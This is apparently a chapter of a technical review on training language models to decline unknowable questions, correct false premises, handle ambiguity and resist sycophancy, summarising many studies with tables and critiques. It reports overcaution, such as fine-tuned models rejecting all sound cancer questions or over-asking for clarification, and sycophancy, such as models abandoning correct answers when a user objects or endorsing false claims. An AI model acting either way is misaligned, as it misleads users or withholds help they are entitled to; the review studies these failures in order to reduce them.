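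The logarithm makes the first term fall steeply as correct answers become rare. In the same example, the gradient on the score for a correct answer is about 0.59, roughly 100 times as large. By the end of the run with this objective, the small Qwen model declined 58% of the training problems and solved 21%. The model must still solve a problem occasionally during training, because the method can't reinforce a solution that never appears.

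Rewarding caution can also help a model succeed. In the game Minesweeper, a player who reveals a mine loses. After training without any reward for stopping safely, Qwen3 4B completed 67.4% of the puzzles and hit a mine in 17.0%. After training with a reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing the puzzle, it completed 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. With the same reward, the standard method again collapsed, and the model neither completed a puzzle nor hit a mine. The researchers suggest that the extra reward steered the model towards safer positions from which it could still win. On the mathematics problems, however, more caution generally meant fewer solutions.

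Training on mathematics also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the trained model's average F1 score for abstention was 0.677 with the most cautious prompt, compared with 0.590 for the official instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B. With a less cautious prompt, the trained model scored only 0.472. Some of the advantage may therefore come from declining more often rather than from better judgment about when to decline. The experiments don't include an SFT model trained on the same problems.

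### Dependence on the instruction

A model trained to decline may do so only when the prompt tells it to. Wang and colleagues trained a model with an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the prompts. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a deployed model receives before the user's message.

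Reinforcement learning may be especially prone to this. It can reward a refusal only after the model has produced one, so a model that never declines without an instruction gets no chance to learn that it should. SFT doesn't have this limitation, because the developer writes the refusal into the target answer.

ConfQA also depended on its instruction, but less completely. With the instruction, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate on DBpedia, SimpleQA and CRAG was 41, 49 and 41 percentage points higher than the original model's rate without it. Without the instruction, the fine-tuned model's rate was only 12, 12 and 4 points higher. Adding the instruction to the original model raised its refusal rate by only 4 to 7 points, so neither the instruction nor the training had much effect without the other.

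The researchers also trained a version without the instruction in its training prompts. It declined to answer 50.2% of the DBpedia questions and got 13.8% wrong, compared with 63.3% and 5.2% for the main version. Training with the instruction made the model more responsive to it.

This dependence can be useful, since a developer could include the instruction for medical questions and leave it out for a quiz game. Arora and colleagues build in such a control deliberately, with prompts that range from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". But users of a general assistant rarely add such instructions. A test that always includes one will overstate how often the model admits ignorance in ordinary use, so evaluators should report results with and without it.

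### Combining knowledge refusals with other training

Production models also learn to refuse harmful requests, and the two kinds of refusal can interact. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, each containing a question the model can't know the answer to, a harmful request and an acceptable version of both. In all six models they examined, the internal changes that distinguished the two refusals from their acceptable versions pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

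A classifier trained to recognize harmful requests also recognized unanswerable questions with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on unanswerable questions recognized harmful requests with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above chance.

When Son and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests first and questions they could not answer second, the models lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reverse order largely avoided these losses. Son and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one training method for each kind of refusal, so developers with other data would need to recheck the order.

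Some developers now treat abstention as a separate part of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models with up to 375 billion parameters. It lists abstention as its own category of training data, alongside others such as search, tool use and long documents. For the largest model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions, one for "instruction following with abstention". They then merged the specialists' weights into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations to correct remaining weaknesses.

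Pairing abstention with instruction following makes sense if refusals depend on instructions, but the merge and the final SFT could each weaken what the specialist learned. The developers report that the merged model kept most of each specialist's gains. They also released checkpoints from every training stage, so other researchers can measure how often the model declines, with and without an instruction, before and after the later training.

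## Training a model to flag false premises and ambiguous questions

When a question rests on a false premise, the model should correct the premise rather than decline to answer. If a user asks why the Harlow Bridge opened late and the model replies that it doesn't know, the user will still wrongly believe that the bridge opened late. Ambiguous questions are different, because they contain no mistake and the passage may answer each possible reading.

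### Extracting, judging and correcting

Handling a false premise takes three steps. For "Why did the Harlow Bridge open late?", the model first has to identify what the question presupposes: that the bridge exists, has opened, and opened late. It then has to judge whether each presupposition is true, and here the passage contradicts the last one. Finally, it has to correct the mistake in its answer: "It didn't open late. It opened on schedule in 1932." The question "Did the Harlow Bridge open late?" needs only an ordinary answer because it doesn't presuppose a delay.

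Some systems use a separate model call for each step. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) calls this approach "decompose then fact-check". Fine-tuning usually combines the steps by training on only the question and the corrected answer, so the model has to learn the first two steps from those examples.

When a question comes with passages, they may support its presupposition, contradict it, or not mention it, as with the Harlow Bridge's third deck. A checker that can only output "true" or "false" has to misclassify presuppositions that the passages don't mention.

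### FalseQA

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, argue that models often know that a premise is false but fail to use that knowledge. GPT-3 told them that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but when they asked whether tigers lay eggs, it said no. (The paper reports that every model passed this second test, but its own table shows one of the five, MACAW-11B, replying that tigers do lay eggs.)

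FalseQA is a data set for training models on questions with obviously false premises. Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 of these questions and explained what was wrong with each. They also changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, they changed a request for software developed by Edison to one for software developed by Bill Gates. Because the two versions are so similar, a model can't easily tell them apart by style.

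Fine-tuning on 256 of these pairs was enough for three models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters to classify more than 70% of test questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With all 1,187 training pairs, MACAW-11B reached 86.6%.

The researchers then trained models to write "tricky question" or "true question" first, followed by an explanation or an answer. The label is much shorter than the text after it, so it has little weight in the ordinary loss. They therefore added a second loss term for the label alone:

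L = L_text + L_label

With all the training pairs, this raised MACAW-11B's classification accuracy from 83.6% to 87.1%.

Training on FalseQA alone also made the models worse at answering ordinary questions. Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing ordinary questions into the training, a method called replay. They took these questions from ARC-DA, a set of school science questions that they also used to test the models. In the table, F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

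| Training of MACAW-11B | False premises flagged | Ordinary questions flagged | F1 on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0% | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs, with replay | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
| All 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| All 1,187 pairs, with replay | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

Replay almost eliminated the needless objections, but the answers remained worse than before training. The objections account for only a small part of the drop in F1. If the model trained on all the pairs had scored zero on the 12.6% of ordinary questions it flagged and answered the rest as well as before, its F1 would have been about 48 instead of 32.3. The training probably also changed how the model worded its answers.

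The final figure of 1.4% may also be too optimistic, because science questions look quite different from FalseQA's trick questions. The reported recall and accuracy imply that the same model still objected to about 12% of the sound versions of the FalseQA questions.

### How often models challenge false premises

FalseQA is now mainly of historical interest. Hu and colleagues noted that the newly released ChatGPT already handled such false-premise questions well. Later studies tested premises that were less absurd or that users stated more insistently.

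In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models 1,104 questions in German about politicians who had supposedly taken part in a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a leading Social Democrat, gave a speech to the Christian Democrats. Each model answered every question three times.

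| Model | Rejected the premise | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

(The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50.05%, but its tables don't support that figure.)

GPT-4o rejected 94.3% of the premises when the politician was doing something unlikely, such as singing karaoke, but only 73.7% when the activity was normal for a conference, such as giving a speech. It also rejected fewer premises when the two parties were politically close. In every case, the error was that the politician was at the conference at all, so the model seems to have relied partly on how odd the whole scene was. Training on absurd premises like FalseQA's may therefore do little to teach a model to reject plausible false ones.

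Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and worded a query about each in five ways. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. In the neutral version, the user asks the model to verify the claim. In the other four, the user mentions having heard it, presents it as widely accepted, asks for help with an article confirming it, or demands a report confirming it. The table shows how often models with reasoning turned on disagreed with false claims.

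| Model | Neutral | Heard | Widely accepted | Article | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

The paper reports that reasoning models fail to challenge 26–42% of false presuppositions. These averages include neutral queries, which presuppose nothing. Excluding them raises the range to about 29–47%.

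In the neutral column, these models failed to reject 16–21% of the false claims, so they lacked the knowledge or judged badly. The further drop in the other columns comes from the wording. In the last two columns, some of it may come from following an instruction to write something that confirms the claim, rather than from missing the false premise. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. In 43% of them, the reasoning left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts.

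Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2–11%. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims, but Qwen3 8B improved only on false ones. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B disagreed with 67.2% of false claims, up from 54.7%, but agreed with only 69.8% of true claims, down from 76.8%, so part of its improvement may come from disagreeing more often in general. The researchers ran their closed models in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models have since replaced them.

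### When more corrections are worth the cost

Suppose that training a model to flag false premises raises its success rate on questions with false premises by 20 percentage points, but lowers it on sound questions by 3 points. If p is the share of questions with false premises, the overall change in percentage points is

change = 20p − 3(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 3/23, or about 13%. Out of 1,000 questions, 130 would then have false premises, and the model would handle 26 more of them properly. It would also mishandle about 26 more of the 870 sound ones.

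Wang and colleagues found false premises in about 13% of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. At 8%, the training in this example would lose about 12 questions per 1,000, and at 21% it would gain about 18. Earlier estimates were 21% for search queries and 25% for Reddit questions, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the share may be higher in fields such as medicine and law.

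The calculation also treats both errors as equally bad. If leaving a false belief uncorrected is twice as bad as objecting to a sound question, the break-even share falls to 3/43, or about 7%.

### Measured losses on sound questions

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of handling false premises on four benchmarks, using Gemini 3 Flash and four smaller open-weight models. An automatic judge scored each response from 1 to 5. To earn a 5, a response had to clearly correct and explain the mistake in a question with a false premise, or answer a sound question without objecting.

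The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash, answering without passages, scored a 5 on Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer. The last column applies the break-even formula, using plain answering as the baseline.

| Approach | False premise fully corrected | Sound question answered without objection | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29% | 100% | – |
| Prompt optimized on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 16% |
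| PreWoMe: comment on the presuppositions, then answer | 87% | 55% | 44% |
| Prompt optimized on false premises only | 97% | 21% | 54% |
| Extract presuppositions and check each one | 57% | 63% | 57% |
| First decide whether the question has a false premise | 92% | 5% | 60% |

Most of these methods would make the model worse overall unless about half of all questions had false premises. The prompt optimized on both false-premise and sound questions comes much closer to being worthwhile. A program wrote this prompt by repeatedly revising it and keeping the versions that scored best. Because the scoring included sound questions, versions that led the model to object needlessly lost points.

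Wang and colleagues assume that 13% of questions have false premises and conclude that plain answering is the best method overall. But in their Gemini results on this benchmark, plain answering and the prompt optimized on both kinds of question each have a weighted score of about 4.65 out of 5, averaged over four ways of supplying evidence.

The trade-off appeared in almost all the comparisons. One exception came from a benchmark of real search queries, where giving Llama 3 8B four retrieved passages, with no instruction about false premises, raised its rate of full corrections from 37% to 51%. The share of sound questions it answered without objection also rose, from 83% to 85%. OLMo 3 7B improved on both measures too. Better evidence can therefore help a model correct more false premises without making it object to more sound questions.

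The scores for sound questions measure only whether the model objected. A wrong answer without an objection could still earn a 5, so these results don't show how many correct answers each method loses. Gemini 3 Flash also judged all the responses, including its own, and the comparison of its scores with human scores didn't include Cancer-Myth.

### Why true premises get rejected

The main problem is judging whether a presupposition is true. When Wang and colleagues supplied the correct list of presuppositions for Cancer-Myth, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With every available passage in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B recognised all the false ones but accepted only 7% of the true ones, so it did hardly better than a program that always replies "false".

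Gemini did better on simpler questions built from a database. Some of these had true presuppositions and others had absurd ones, such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. With web search, Gemini recognised 94% of the false presuppositions and accepted 76% of the true ones.

Even 76% is too low for a question with several presuppositions. If a checker accepts each true presupposition with probability s, and its errors are independent, it will accept all k of them with probability sᵏ. At s = 0.76, it would accept fewer than half of sound questions with three presuppositions. To accept 95% of them, it would need an s of about 0.98.

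According to Wang and colleagues, the checkers tend to reject whatever they can't verify. Some presuppositions, such as a relative's diagnosis, are impossible to look up. Letting the checkers reply "not mentioned" might avoid many of these false alarms, but their prompt in these experiments allowed only "true" or "false".

On the database questions, Llama 3 8B accepted 44% of true presuppositions when given four passages, up from 23% without evidence, but only 13% when given all the available passages. This is a concern for grounded answering, which often involves long prompts full of loosely related passages.

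### Fine-tuning on harder premises

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct using the method of Hu and colleagues. On Cancer-Myth, the model's rate of full corrections rose from 1% to 62%. But it also rejected all 100 sound questions, which it had answered without objection before training.

The choice of training questions probably explains this. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so the researchers used sound questions from ARC-DA, which were about other subjects. Every cancer question in training therefore had a false premise, and the model could lower its loss by objecting to every question about cancer.

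For CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum, the training included questions with false premises and sound questions from the same source. The trained model still accepted most sound questions, but it did worse on both kinds. Its rate of full corrections fell from 20% to 13%, and the share of sound questions it answered without objection fell from 97% to 92%.

Many of the questions are about science or technology, so a 7-billion-parameter model may not know enough to judge their premises. Teaching it to write corrections it can't derive from its own knowledge could encourage guessing, as with the unknown facts that Gekhman and colleagues studied. FalseQA avoided this problem by using premises that almost anyone can judge. But the 7-billion-parameter result comes from only one model and one set of training settings, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't work on harder premises.

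Passages could supply the missing knowledge. A developer could pair the question "Why did the Harlow Bridge open late?" with two versions of a passage, one saying that the bridge opened on schedule and the other that a strike delayed it. The target answer would correct the premise in the first case and explain the delay in the second. Because the question is the same, the model can't tell from the question's topic or style whether to object. RBA uses the same principle for refusals. FalseQA and its successors don't test whether this would work for false premises, because they train models on questions without passages.

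### False claims in the training text

Every training example of this kind contains a false claim, which the model might learn. Masking the prompt offers some protection because it excludes the claim in the user's question from the loss. If a developer instead trained on whole documents, such as fact-checking articles that quote a rumour before rejecting it, the model would also learn to reproduce the rumour.

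But if the target answer repeats the claim, as in "It isn't true that the bridge opened late", SFT makes those words more likely too. Writing "It opened on schedule in 1932" avoids the repetition, but the user may be less sure which assumption was wrong. The masked words can still affect training, because the model processes them before it predicts the answer.

These are predictions based on how the loss works, not measured effects. A developer could test them by training one model with masking and one without, then asking both neutral questions about the false premises in the training set. If the unmasked model accepted more of those premises, masking would have helped. A third model, trained on targets that never repeat the false claim, would show whether the wording of the correction matters.

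### Choosing how to handle an ambiguous question

When a question is ambiguous, the model can answer each reading, ask the user which one they mean, or decline to answer. If the passage covers every likely reading, as it does for the Harlow Bridge's completion date, answering each one is simplest.

Sometimes the missing detail is something only the user knows. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The law requires two years of continuous service, but the employee has worked for only fourteen months and hasn't mentioned it. An unqualified "yes" would be wrong, even though the system had found the right law. The model could ask how long the employee has worked there, or reply, "Yes, if you have at least two years of continuous service." If the passages didn't contain the rule, more detail from the user wouldn't help,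 and the model should decline to answer.

The best response to an ambiguous question depends on how heavily errors and extra exchanges are penalized. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 0. If the model's best guess at the user's meaning has a 70% chance of being right, guessing earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Asking first earns 0.7 if the extra exchange carries a 0.3-point penalty and the user's reply leads to a correct answer. Covering two readings earns 0.9 if the penalty for the longer answer is 0.1.

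In general, if the guess is right with probability q, a wrong answer costs w, and asking costs c, asking is better than guessing when

c < (1 − q)(1 + w)

In this example the right-hand side is 0.6. It would be only 0.1 if the guess were 95% likely to be right, and a clarifying question, with a penalty of 0.3, would then be an annoyance. Training data should therefore include questions that are technically ambiguous but have one obvious reading, with a direct answer as the target. Otherwise the model may learn to ask too often, a problem similar to over-refusal.

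### Training on three actions

PassiveQA tries to teach these decisions through SFT. For each question, the model chooses to answer, ask or abstain, and a separate component then writes the response. Under Baidya's definition, the model should answer if no information is missing, ask if the user could supply what is missing, and abstain if they couldn't. The model has no separate action for answering each reading of an ambiguous question.

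He first tested three systems on 900 questions, 300 for each action. All three used Mistral 7B Instruct without fine-tuning. The second had better search, and the third checked whether the evidence was sufficient before answering.

| System | Questions answered | Answered when it should have asked or abstained | Correctly asked | Correctly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 67.3% | 42.7% | 2.0% | 26.0% |
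| Better search | 78.7% | 51.7% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Checks before answering | 54.0% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 13.3% |

The paper calls the third column the "hallucination rate". This column is consistent with the other figures only if it is the share of all questions that the system answered when, according to the label, it should have asked for clarification or abstained. It therefore measures how often the system wrongly chose to answer, not how often it invented facts.

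The third system has the lowest rate, but it also answered the fewest questions. In all three systems, 63–66% of the answers were to questions they shouldn't have answered. Choosing which questions to answer at random would give 67%, because two-thirds of the test questions call for asking or abstaining.

Baidya then fine-tuned the same model with two passes through 9,000 examples. The prompts included facts from a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities. The fine-tuned model's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three actions, was 55.6%, compared with 35.3% for the best system without fine-tuning. It abstained on 58.1% of the questions where it should have, up from 13.3%. These gains are large, but the figures are not directly comparable because the fine-tuned model's test had 5,218 questions and the earlier test had 900.

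According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning also lowered the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 33.8%. But the third system, which had no fine-tuning, has the same 33.8% rate. The match may be a coincidence or a mistake, so the reported drop is weak evidence that fine-tuning reduced hallucinations.

The labels raise further doubts. Baidya built the training set from four existing data sets, and at least a quarter of the "ask" examples come from QuAC, a collection of conversations about Wikipedia articles. He labelled a turn "ask" if it was marked for a follow-up in QuAC. That mark is meant to encourage the person asking to continue with the topic, and doesn't mean the question was unclear. One of these examples is a question about where someone called Bernie was born, and answering it may need only the right passage.

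The data sets also differ in which actions they include. Every HotpotQA question is labelled "answer", and no question from ContractNLI, a set of legal contracts, is labelled "ask". A model could therefore improve its score by recognising which data set a question came from, much as the fine-tuned Qwen model could rely on the subject of cancer. Testing the model on a data set left out of training would help rule this out.

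Asking a clarifying question, even when it is the right choice, is useful only if it leads to a better answer. PassiveQA's scores cover only the model's choice of action, so they don't show whether clarifying questions reduce wrong answers. To measure that, an evaluator would have to supply the user's reply, grade the final answer, and compare the result with that of a model that answers immediately. The evaluator should also count how often the model asks for clarification when the question is already clear.

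## Fine-tuning a model to contradict false user claims

If a user says "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1928, didn't it?" and the date is wrong, the error is stated openly, so the model doesn't have to extract it from the question as it does with a false premise. The model may also give the right date when asked neutrally. Training against this kind of sycophancy therefore mainly involves changing how the model responds to users who contradict the facts, rather than teaching it those facts.

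### Whether people prefer agreement

If people tend to choose responses that agree with them, preference training on their choices will teach a model to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in three collections of human choices. An automatic grader rated each response on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The table shows how the preferred response compared with the alternative.

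| Data set | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference is weak, and some of it is harmless. For example, when the user made a valid factual claim, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one in all three data sets, by 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 percentage points.

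The results were less consistent when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The main breakdown has no row for false factual claims, the most relevant kind here. The comparison also can't show that people chose a response because it agreed with them, since an agreeable response may be better in other ways. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually came from different models.

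Even a weak preference can matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, a model may learn that agreement in general earns a reward, and then agree with users who are wrong. They didn't test this by training a model on the human choices, but they did test automated judges. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with grading instructions that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the instructions that emphasized them. They had picked those values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that emphasizing certain values can increase inappropriate agreement, but not that it usually does.

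### Conflicting results on instruction tuning

Instruction tuning could also make a model more agreeable, because it teaches the model to do what the user's message asks. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM models survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research that had no correct answers. After instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's stated opinion 26.0% more often. The researchers suggest that the tuning data didn't help the model distinguish an opinion from an instruction. The effect isn't inevitable, since ChatGPT and Bard showed little sycophancy in the researchers' preliminary tests.

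Two later studies compared base and instruction-tuned models on factual questions and reached opposite conclusions. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. They measured how often the model switched to the paragraph's answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph. The paragraph appeared either in a separate user turn or in an assistant turn, as if the model had written it. The table averages their results over three sources of questions.

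| Model | In user's turn: base | In user's turn: tuned | In assistant's turn: base | In assistant's turn: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.1% | 70.6% | 63.2% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 80.9% | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.5% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.9% | 77.1% | 61.8% | 74.4% |

All four tuned models accepted more misinformation from the user than their base versions did. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's reliance from the assistant's turn to the user's. But three of the four also accepted more misinformation from the assistant's turn, so greater reliance on the user can't fully explain the results.

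A simpler explanation is that tuned models are better at following instructions, and the instruction here was to choose an answer "based on the document". GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. When the prompt also included an instruction to use its own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, it accepted misinformation 69% less often on one set of questions. (The paper's text gives this as a fall of 69.1 percentage points, which is impossible because the rate averaged only 44% without the added instruction.) The same instruction made little difference to the small open models.

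Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, used single sentences instead of paragraphs. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each correct answer with a false one, and worded each false claim in 19 ways, such as "The capital of France is London" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London." After each sentence, they asked the model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. They counted the model as accepting the claim only if it rejected the true answer and affirmed the false one. They excluded facts the model got wrong without the false sentence, and inconsistent replies such as "yes" to both Paris and London.

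Here the base models were generally at least as likely as the tuned ones to accept the false claim. The main exception was Qwen3 8B, whose tuned version accepted it 18.1% more often. Du and colleagues suggest that tuned models resist false claims because tuning teaches them to attend more to instructions in the prompt, but that would more naturally make them more likely to accept the claims.

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its tuned version was much more susceptible than its base version in the experiment with paragraphs and much less susceptible in the one with single sentences. Length alone probably doesn't explain it either. Han and colleagues found that lengthening the misinformation didn't consistently make tuned models accept it more often. Pandere and colleagues also tried longer false passages in *Rewired or Gated?*,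 and their tuned models still followed these less often than the base models did. The most likely cause is the instruction to answer from the document, but the paragraphs were also written to persuade, and no experiment has changed only the instruction.

Instruction tuning seems to make models more likely to use a document when told to, as grounded answering requires, and it can make them less likely to accept a false sentence presented on its own. It therefore doesn't simply make models believe whatever a user tells them. Neither study isolates deference to the user's opinion. The PaLM experiment comes closer, but its questions had no right answers.

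### Training examples in which the user's opinion is no help

Wei and colleagues also developed a simple method for training against sycophancy, which later researchers have used as a standard comparison. They build the training examples in three steps.

They first used 17 public data sets of labelled text to make statements they knew to be true or false. For example, if a data set labels "this movie is great" as positive, a program can write the true statement that it "is positive sentiment" and the false statement that it "is not positive sentiment".

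They then added a user who agreed or disagreed with the statement, whether or not it was true. The user had a randomly chosen name, age and university, and always claimed to be a professor with a doctorate in linguistics. The target answer depended only on whether the statement was true.

| Statement | User's opinion | Target |
|---|---|---|
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree |
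| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree |

If these four cases are equally common, a model that always agrees with the user is wrong half the time. A model that uses only the user's opinion does best by giving each option a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 on the choice between them. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.95, based on its stored knowledge, has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore favours using that knowledge over agreeing with the user.

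Before training, the researchers removed statements that the model couldn't judge. They took 100,000 examples, deleted the user's opinion from each, and asked the model whether it agreed with the statement. If it answered wrongly, they dropped the original example from that model's training set. They mixed what remained with ordinary instruction data, at a ratio of five to one, and trained for 1,000 steps. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, which had 540 billion parameters.

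### Why the filter matters

Suppose the statement is "foo + bar = baz", an example from the paper. The model cannot determine whether this is true, and the user's opinion doesn't help. It can keep the loss down only by giving both options equal probability, so the example teaches it to guess when a user expresses an opinion. Unknown facts cause a similar problem in ordinary instruction tuning.

When Wei and colleagues trained the 62-billion-parameter model without the filter, it behaved erratically on a test with false sums. When they used the filter to remove every statement the model had answered wrongly, it was almost always right.

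However, a single yes-or-no check is a leaky filter because a model that guesses will pass half the time. If the model knows a share k of the statements and guesses on the rest, the share of unknown statements among those that pass is

(1 − k)/2 ÷ [k + (1 − k)/2] = (1 − k)/(1 + k)

If a model knows 60% of the statements, the filter lowers the share of unknown ones from 40% to 25%. If the model knows only 10%, the filter helps little, lowering the share from 90% to 82%.

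### Results on opinions and false sums

The addition test used 2,500 false statements such as "1 + 1 = 956446". When the prompt included no user opinion, every instruction-tuned PaLM model except the smallest rejected almost all of them. When a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor agreed with the false sum, the models tended to agree too. After training on the synthetic data, the larger models rejected nearly every false sum, whether or not the user agreed with it.

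The training data had no mathematics, so what the models learned applied beyond the subjects in the examples. But every sum in the test was false, so a model that had only learned to disagree would also get a perfect score. The balanced training data makes this unlikely, but a better test would include true sums that the user rejects.

The 8-billion-parameter model ended up agreeing with every false sum, and the filter didn't help. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model had passed the filter mostly by guessing, as the calculation above would predict for a model with little knowledge.

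The improvement on survey questions was smaller. The trained models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often, depending on the model. For the smallest model the drop was 8.8%, about a third of the 26.0% increase that had come with instruction tuning. None of the synthetic examples was about a matter of opinion, so some of what the models learned must have carried over to the survey questions.

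### Changing only some of the attention heads

Fine-tuning a whole model to resist false user claims can damage its other abilities. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this with supervised pinpoint tuning, which updates only the parts of the model that seem to produce sycophancy.

In a follow-up test, the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 2 13B Chat apologized almost every time and gave up 81% of its correct answers.

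To find the parts of the model responsible, the researchers measured how much more it preferred to begin its reply to that objection with "Apologies" than with "Yes". They then replaced one attention head's output with the output it produced when the user said "I do think that is true" instead. If the preference for apologizing dropped, that head had contributed to it. Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. When the researchers disabled the most influential ones in turn, the apology rate fell from 100% to 18%.

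They then fine-tuned only these heads (pinpoint tuning). In the training conversations, the model kept its first answer if it was right, and apologized and corrected it if it was wrong. They also fine-tuned all the weights on the same conversations (full SFT). Each cell in the table gives the result before training, after full SFT and after pinpoint tuning.

| Model | Correct answers kept after the objection | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Writing code (HumanEval) |
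|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 / 80.0 / 80.3% | 24.7 / 14.6 / 23.5% | 16.5 / 2.4 / 17.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.9 / 84.1 / 86.7% | 33.9 / 25.3 / 35.5% | 23.2 / 18.3 / 20.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.7 / 86.1 / 91.3% | 49.5 / 45.3 / 51.2% | 37.8 / 8.9 / 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 / 78.5 / 84.7% | 42.6 / 32.5 / 43.8% | 29.3 / 20.1 / 36.0% |

Both methods made the models much firmer, but full SFT lowered every mathematics and coding score, some of them drastically. Pinpoint tuning had little effect on these scores or improved them. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require reasoning, full SFT lowered Mistral's score from 65.8% to 8.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and some of the apparent loss of ability may be a failure to answer in the expected format.

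The benefit of pinpoint tuning depends only partly on which heads are tuned. Llama 2 13B kept 74% of its correct answers on average when Chen and colleagues tuned 64 random heads, compared with 87% when they tuned the 64 selected heads and 19% before training. LoRA applied to the whole model reached 80%, with a mathematics score of 37.9%, slightly higher than with pinpoint tuning. Much of the protection seems to come from limiting how much the model can change. A developer could therefore start with LoRA, which is already common, and select heads only if the result isn't good enough.

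### Rewarding answers without knowing which are correct

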